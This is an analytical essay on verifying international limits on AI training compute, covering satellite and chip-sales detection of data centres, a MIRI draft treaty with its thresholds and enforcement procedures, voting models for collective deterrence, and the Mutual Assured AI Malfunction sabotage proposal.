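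Researchers have also given detection less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into 15 categories for keeping monitored chips compliant, 11 for tracking new ones and 8 for finding hidden ones. Two of the proposals contain no measures for finding hidden chips.

If tracking worked perfectly from the first day of an agreement, inspectors would need to find only the chips that already existed. That stock is growing quickly, so the longer governments wait to start tracking, the more chips inspectors will have to find. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

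### What satellites can see

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best sign of a data centre visible from above. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Towers beside a building that small stand out. In American survey data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 1-megawatt site is harder to identify because its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket.

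The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

At 95 per cent confidence, the four misses rule out only detection rates above about 53 per cent for small sites. The largest site the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so these results don't show whether the program starts to fail at 4 megawatts or at 9. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were ten and the program detected them all, the true detection rate for such sites could still be as low as 74 per cent.

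They don't report a false alarm rate either, which matters as much as the detection rate in a search of a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms. Electricity records could eliminate many of them because, unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. If the records cleared 99 out of 100 false alarms, only ten would remain. But if each method independently recognised 90 per cent of real data centres, requiring both methods to agree would reduce the detection rate to 81 per cent.

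Electricity records also become less useful at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, which is probably an undercount but still few enough to inspect one by one. Pilz and Heim put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a data centre of that size. Getting the records also requires cooperation from electricity companies in the suspected country, whereas inspectors can use satellites without anyone's permission.

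All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of this range would be difficult.

### A map of the largest sites

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centres gives a better idea of what a persistent search can achieve. The map's *Methodology* says researchers start from news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits also help, because American companies usually need them for diesel generators. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the researchers combined images of cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

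Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure is out of date, as Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its map covered 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The early figure therefore reflected how long Epoch AI had been looking, and its decision to start with the largest sites, more than the limits of what a search could find.

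Even so, the map doesn't test whether secret sites can be found, because most of the data centres on it are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing, which is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing. It also notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips without obvious cooling fans outside. A site well above 10 megawatts can therefore lack the fans that are supposed to identify it.

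Outside researchers have estimated the computing capacity of at least one large site in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by that measure. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 is 1.112 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have nearly 80,000.

### Chips with a known owner

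A search can also start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

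According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by dividing total sales among the big buyers, using chip makers' statements about their customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' spending. It does not trace individual chips. This method works fairly well because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But a company's share of sales does not show which buildings its chips are in or who is renting them.

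Chips without a named owner are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, and national laboratories. The size of this category is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the institute corrected an error that had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. The same entry puts the error at about 5 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million "chips" are probably H100-equivalents too.

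### How long a hidden run would take

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on the limit. At 40 per cent of the peak speed that the European guidelines assume for an H100, 10,000 of them together perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second

The time a site needs to reach a given limit is then the limit divided by its speed:

| Size of site in H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
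|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Proposed treaties have set limits on training compute ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a site at the edge of detection, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, is almost useless to a violator because the model would be obsolete long before the run ended. To finish in time, a violator would need something like 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 100 megawatts. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the 10,000-chip site could complete a forbidden run between two satellite passes over a cloudy region, and a site a tenth as large could do it in a month.

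These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. At the same utilisation, that would halve every figure in the table, so 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ in about two weeks and 10²⁷ in four years. Satellites detect heat and buildings, so more efficient chips would also shorten training without making a site easier to see. If chips performed twice as many operations per watt, a 10-megawatt site would finish in half the time.

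Longer training runs are also more likely to be caught. Suppose the other side has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run that reaches it takes about a month, so p, the probability of detection, is 0.1. Even if a response were certain, p × r would be below the 0.25 required in the first worked example. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the run takes about ten months and p rises to 0.65. An enforcer would then need to respond to about four in ten detected violations. A higher limit is easier to enforce, but it also permits more powerful models.

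### Staff, suppliers and trade records

Employees can report a secret site even if it looks ordinary from above, but a site with fewer employees is less likely to be reported. If each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance that at least one reports it is 95 per cent with 300 employees but only 26 per cent with 30. Hand-picking loyal staff would lower both figures.

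Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' public statements and private documents could also reveal undeclared sites. They expect news reports, social media and satellite images to be most useful when inspectors can then visit suspicious places.

American export controls show how many chips existing supply-chain checks can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, less than half of the median. Those alone would be enough for about 30 sites that are each barely large enough to detect. A treaty that registered every chip at the factory should do better, since the export controls never required such a register.

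Public trade statistics sometimes contain discrepancies that could indicate chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips, but it appeared after the goods had moved and does not show where they are now.

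### Training spread over several sites

The calculations so far assume that a training run needs a single site. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that methods with less communication between chips could allow frontier-scale training without a large data centre, and argues that regulations must therefore be designed to detect such training.

The published tests are much smaller than a frontier run. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes experiments in which Google DeepMind used one such method to train models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters. These models scored about as well as models trained in the usual way. If the largest used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, it took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/500 of the lowest proposed limit. The results make it plausible that the method would work for a larger run, but they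 do not show how efficient it would be.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy debates often confuse. Distributed training spreads a run over several clusters, while decentralised training uses computing power contributed by a community. A decentralised run has no single site to inspect, but a project that recruits volunteers is hard to keep secret. For a treaty between rival states, the greater worry is a run distributed over several sites under one government's control.

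More sites also give the other side more chances to find one. Suppose a single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents has a 90 per cent chance of discovery. If the same hardware is split among ten sites of 1,000, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent. If each has a 2 per cent chance, it is 18 per cent. The evidence on small sites is too weak to tell which of these chances is more realistic. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others through shared staff or purchases.

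Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because they think sites of around 5,000 chips could take part in a large training run together. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small sites. A register of chips works the same way whether an owner keeps them in one building or in ten, but it cannot help with chips sold before it existed. Inspectors would still need to search for hidden sites that use those older chips.

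### What intelligence services might add

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that combining methods could cover the gaps in each one. This helps less with small sites, where all the methods become weaker together because a small site has less cooling equipment, uses less power, employs fewer people and buys fewer parts.

Intelligence services also have informants and intercepted communications, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that they may still be able to find sites smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents. They stress that this figure comes from a single public analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not rule out detecting smaller ones. Not knowing what the other side's services can see may deter a cautious government from cheating. But a treaty cannot depend entirely on intelligence services, because evidence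 from secret sources is hard to show to others.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not specify what response should follow detection, or what that response would need to deter violations.

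## A proposed treaty cap on training compute

Detecting a forbidden training run achieves little unless somebody acts on it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that covers both the limit and the response to violations. They work at MIRI and want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to make it safe. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

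Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

### The thresholds

The draft sorts training runs by the computation they use. Scher and colleagues describe the figures as best guesses.

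| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exemptions |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list, because a new technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

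The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a low level that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, so people could go on using them. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop developers from improving these older models very much.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also argue that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and that a cap set too high could be disastrous. They therefore set the cap below the level used for frontier models in 2025, which also leaves some room for better training methods.

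### Chips and research

Owners would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site within 120 days. They would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories would have to stop making AI chips that the coalition could not track.

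Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, a group of chips too small to require monitoring could break the limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, after 73 days. The draft lets the Technical Body lower the 16-chip threshold, but Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips would already be hard to find.

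The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Where the Technical Body prohibits a line of research, members must not fund, teach or publish it. Each country would penalise its own offenders, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, which makes it hard to staff a large secret project without being noticed. They concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape detection.

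### Who decides that a state has broken the treaty

The draft sets out a graduated procedure:

1. A state that suspects another notifies it. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the Council agrees, the host country must grant access within 24 hours.
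3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. The Council can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to seizing chips and destroying them by military force.

Because the Council needs consensus and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of a breach, the United States or China could block an inspection of one of its own sites. The procedure is better suited to the countries outside the Council, which have far fewer chips.

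The draft also lets any member state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take Protective Actions without the Council's permission. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also announce its target and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. But the United States or China could block an unfavourable finding about its own action. In a dispute between the two, each would have to tolerate the other's violation or act alone, much as it would without a treaty.

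The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but may still be too long. At the speeds assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁵ in three days. A government that openly broke the treaty at such a site could finish the training run before its explanation was due. The inspectors there would notice, and other states could treat the breach as an emergency. Those states would have much longer to respond if a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same site ten months.

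### Missed violations and false alarms

The number of states that must agree to a punishment affects both how often a coalition punishes real violations and how often it punishes an innocent state. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies this trade-off for a military alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate.

In his model, each member votes for retaliation with probability p after a real attack and with probability q after a false alarm. If all n members have the same p and vote independently, the chance that at least m of them vote to retaliate after a real attack is

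the sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Replacing p with q gives the chance of retaliating by mistake. One of the cases Aambø tested has four members with p = 0.75 and q = 0.10, which gives these results:

| Votes needed out of four | Response to a real attack | Response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34% |
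| 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.01% |

Aambø scored each rule by subtracting its response rate to false alarms from its response rate to real attacks. Requiring two votes out of four did best overall, with average response rates of 92 per cent to real attacks and 12 per cent to false alarms across 13 cases. Giving one designated member the whole decision did worst, because nobody could correct that member's mistakes.

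This scoring doesn't account for how often false alarms occur. Suppose the coalition faces one real violation and 19 false alarms a year. If a response requires two votes, the coalition would expect about one justified response and one mistaken one a year. If it requires three, the coalition would expect 0.74 justified responses and only 0.07 mistaken ones. A coalition that expects many false alarms, or whose response might start a war, should therefore require more votes than Aambø's scoring suggests.

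The same formula can be applied to the MIRI draft. If the accused is a third country and the two Council members judge as Aambø's did, the rules compare as follows:

| Who must decide to act | Response to a real violation | Response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both Council members | 56% | 1% |
| Either Council member alone | 94% | 19% |
| Any one of ten capable states | Almost 100% | 65% |

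The draft requires the first rule for an inspection but allows a military strike under the last, so the more dangerous step needs less agreement. States would presumably want stronger evidence before attacking, but even if each of the ten had only a 1 per cent chance of acting on a false alarm, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 per cent.

Requiring both members to agree can also weaken deterrence. Aambø's condition for deterrence replaces p × r in the earlier inequality with the chance of a collective response. In the earlier example with a gain of 90 and a loss of 30, that chance must exceed 75 per cent. The chance of getting two votes out of four would exceed this threshold, but the chance of both Council members agreeing would not.

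These calculations assume that members make independent mistakes, which Aambø admits is unrealistic because allies share intelligence. If all four relied on the same report and always voted alike, they would respond to 75 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms under every rule. The MIRI draft has the United States and China run separate verification efforts, which should make their errors less likely to coincide.

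### States outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. They could also stop those countries from renting chips remotely. Joining would therefore be the main legal way to obtain chips, which would give countries that cannot make their own a considerable incentive to join.

Protective Actions may also target states that never joined. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time, and it can still be targeted after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

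The draft justifies force against such states under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. This is open to challenge because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other, but a country outside the treaty has made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. They say these show that such measures are possible but do not guarantee success against AI projects.

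### Why the proposed limits differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in four proposals: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring from | Ban on processing speeds above |
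|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second |

Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure is less firm than the others. They give 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and most of their argument is about how to enforce a limit rather than where to set it.

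Part of the gap comes from different views of what regulators can do. With a cap of 10²⁷ and licences from 10²⁵, a regulator would judge the models in between one by one, and the ban would be a backstop. Scher and colleagues reject this because they think nobody, regulators included, knows how to align very advanced models with human values. They therefore set the ban at a level below which they expect models to be harmless even if nobody can judge them.

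The limit on processing speed also makes the 10²⁷ FLOP cap stricter than it looks. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP a second equals the peak output of about 10,000 H100s. If it applied to all the hardware used in a training run, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years. A 90-day run could use at most about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 80 times the MIRI limit rather than 1,000 times.

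A high cap is easier to enforce but leaves less margin if models become dangerous at less compute than expected. Any cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, so a high cap also leaves less time before developers can train dangerous models within it.

### How a fixed cap decays

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given result by g each year. After t years, the result needs

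computation needed today / gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year (g = 3), a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years. The training run would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 25 months. At this rate, the thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest caps equals about 6.3 years of progress.

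The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That study found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The ends of this interval lead to very different results:

| Halving time | Yearly gain | Needed after three years for a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ |
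|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost 4 years |
| About 8 months | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 25 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP | 17 months |

Even this range may be too narrow for 2026. Ho and colleagues measured how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, so their estimate leaves out most of the later gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer.

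Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If progress were steady, the coalition would have some warning that its cap was becoming too loose, but it might have none before a jump of that size.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly because of this decay. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10²² in three years, and an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could train it in 27 days. If the restrictions hypothetically cut the yearly gain to 1.2 times, a tenfold improvement would take more than 12 years instead of about two. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how much a research ban would slow progress, leaving that to future research.

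### Who can lower the cap

To keep the same models out of reach as training methods become three times as efficient each year, the coalition would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The cap would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring now begins, in a little over four years.

The Technical Body would test models from the monitored range to see whether they were becoming more capable with the same amount of computation. If delay posed a security risk, its Director-General could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto the change.

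Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to relax its limits. But it also lets a government that wants looser limits veto every reduction and leave an outdated cap in place. The drafters could avoid this by writing a yearly reduction into the treaty and requiring consensus to stop it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the cap when a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less computation. Each reduction would be based on evidence, but it would come only after someone had trained the more efficient model. They recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

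### Objections and replies

One objection is that a government could hide chips from the inspectors. Scher and colleagues reply that intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that national authorities can trace smaller ones through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews. This is a good answer when companies hide chips from their government, but a weaker one when the government itself is hiding them. For that case, the draft relies on spying, challenge inspections, and asylum for whistleblowers.

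Enforcing the treaty against a great power is harder. Scher and colleagues say that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use force as a last resort, and that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. But the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb either one's data centres is hard to believe. Some options that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft are more promising. Each side could install switches that let it disable the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Either option would allow a cheaper, faster response than an air strike, if engineers could build devices that neither side could bypass.

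Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as some critics would prefer. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, they say, controlling training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models are used for. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously have this ability. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research. Although it based this on expected progress, the announcement suggests that what Scher and colleagues wrote may not hold much longer. A treaty signed now might already need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

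Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would also forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. They would limit these losses by letting people use existing models and develop specialised ones, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies the rest. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave a lower one. A smaller risk could still justify the treaty, but the case for a halt lasting decades would be less clear.

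Others fear that a state with the power to monitor chips and researchers would abuse it. Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give as few as one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose narrow powers and international oversight to reduce the risk of abuse.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready for their treaty, and suggest starting with declarations and exchanges of information. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent signatories launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which sought a less detailed agreement much sooner. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with means of enforcement.

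Governments had not agreed to a treaty cap on training compute by early December 2026. Representatives from 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. One of the dialogue's co-chairs called the risks very real but said governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

In September, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call comes closer to a declared limit than most diplomatic texts on AI, but it doesn't specify the thresholds or what the states would do once they met. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists 18 other countries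 whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it, not including the United States or China.

President Trump told the General Assembly that month that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Without American consent, the MIRI draft could not operate, and an agreement on red lines would leave out many of the leading developers.

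At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. That deadline is almost a year after the one in the Global Call. The summit ended with a call for states to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade member states.

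## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

The draft treaty gives the United States and China no joint way to punish each other for a breach. If one country broke the treaty, the other would have to tolerate the breach or act alone. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that states face this same choice, and it can begin without a treaty. Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that would give a rival lasting dominance.

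### The proposal of March 2025

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could resist, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Other states would fear for their survival in both cases, so the three men expect them to disable such a project before it is complete. If every government knows this, none should dare to seek a monopoly.

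Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion" because each generation would build a better one. According to MIRI, he expects a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. He is less definite about other possible lines. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman skill at hacking or at making biological weapons would be enough to trigger the strategy, Hendrycks answered that "it would depend".

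The response is a series of steps known as an escalation ladder. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. They could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other government a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the proposal against its critics. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anybody plans for it, and that some preparation would make this less dangerous:

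- Governments should tell each other which developments would lead to which step on the ladder, and keep discussing where the lines are.
- They should not protect AI projects so heavily that a rival takes it for a drastic escalation.
- They should let each other verify what their data centres are doing, at first through simple measures and later through inspections assisted by AI.

The original proposal also recommended building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

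### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM combines a forecast of how states will behave with a recommendation that they should make this behaviour more orderly. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates the two. For the forecast, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened. He gives each of three premises a probability, on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

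| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | China could not trust an American promise of restraint | China would fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
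| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance in AI | Washington might think China was bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so on his own figures the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. The remaining 17 per cent is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These figures imply about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes.

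The figures are one analyst's judgments, and small changes in them affect the result considerably. It would be 15 per cent if each probability were ten points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as countries recognized the possibility, but there is little public evidence for this forecast so far. A month later, MIRI asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might never become public, and governments may not yet believe that a rival is close to superintelligence, so their apparent inaction in 2025 is only weak evidence against the forecast.

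Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how one ranks three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People who think researchers almost certainly can't make superintelligence safe without more time may accept a risk of war to get it. Others may reject that risk because they think researchers will probably succeed without the extra time, or because they are very reluctant to share the future with China's government.

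This disagreement leads to opposite policies. A government that wants MAIM to work would leave its AI projects partly visible to foreign spies and within reach of their cyberattacks, since a rival with milder options has less reason to send missiles. A government that prefers to race would harden its data centres and promise severe retaliation. The first policy risks theft, because if Chinese intelligence can watch a laboratory, it can also steal a model from it.

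### A line that only inspectors could see

MIRI tests the proposal against its seven conditions for deterrence and finds the most serious problems in the first three, which concern the red line. AI already does part of AI research and will probably do more each year. A developer can therefore approach full automation without taking a step that looks decisive to other countries.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this objection. Even METR, with access to the company's own records, could not be sure whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerating research. That threshold comes well before full automation, so true recursion might be easier to recognise. But a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from much less evidence than METR.

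An earlier line, at abilities that would make automated AI research possible, would cover much of ordinary AI development, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to allow. This is because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too.

MIRI also says the proposal's reasoning is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage would give states enough leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is believable only if a state can tell when a rival has crossed the limit, and it needs inspections to do that.

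MIRI sees one way around this problem. A state could threaten to attack targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or something unrelated to AI, unless its rival let inspectors in. MIRI regards this as unprecedented blackmail. The rival would have good reason to resist, and inspectors could hardly trust what the rival showed them under this pressure.

### Four obstacles to observing a rival

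Even if two governments agreed on a line, they would have to watch each other's progress towards it. Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

The visible signs of a rival's progress may be the wrong ones to watch. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model much cheaper to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

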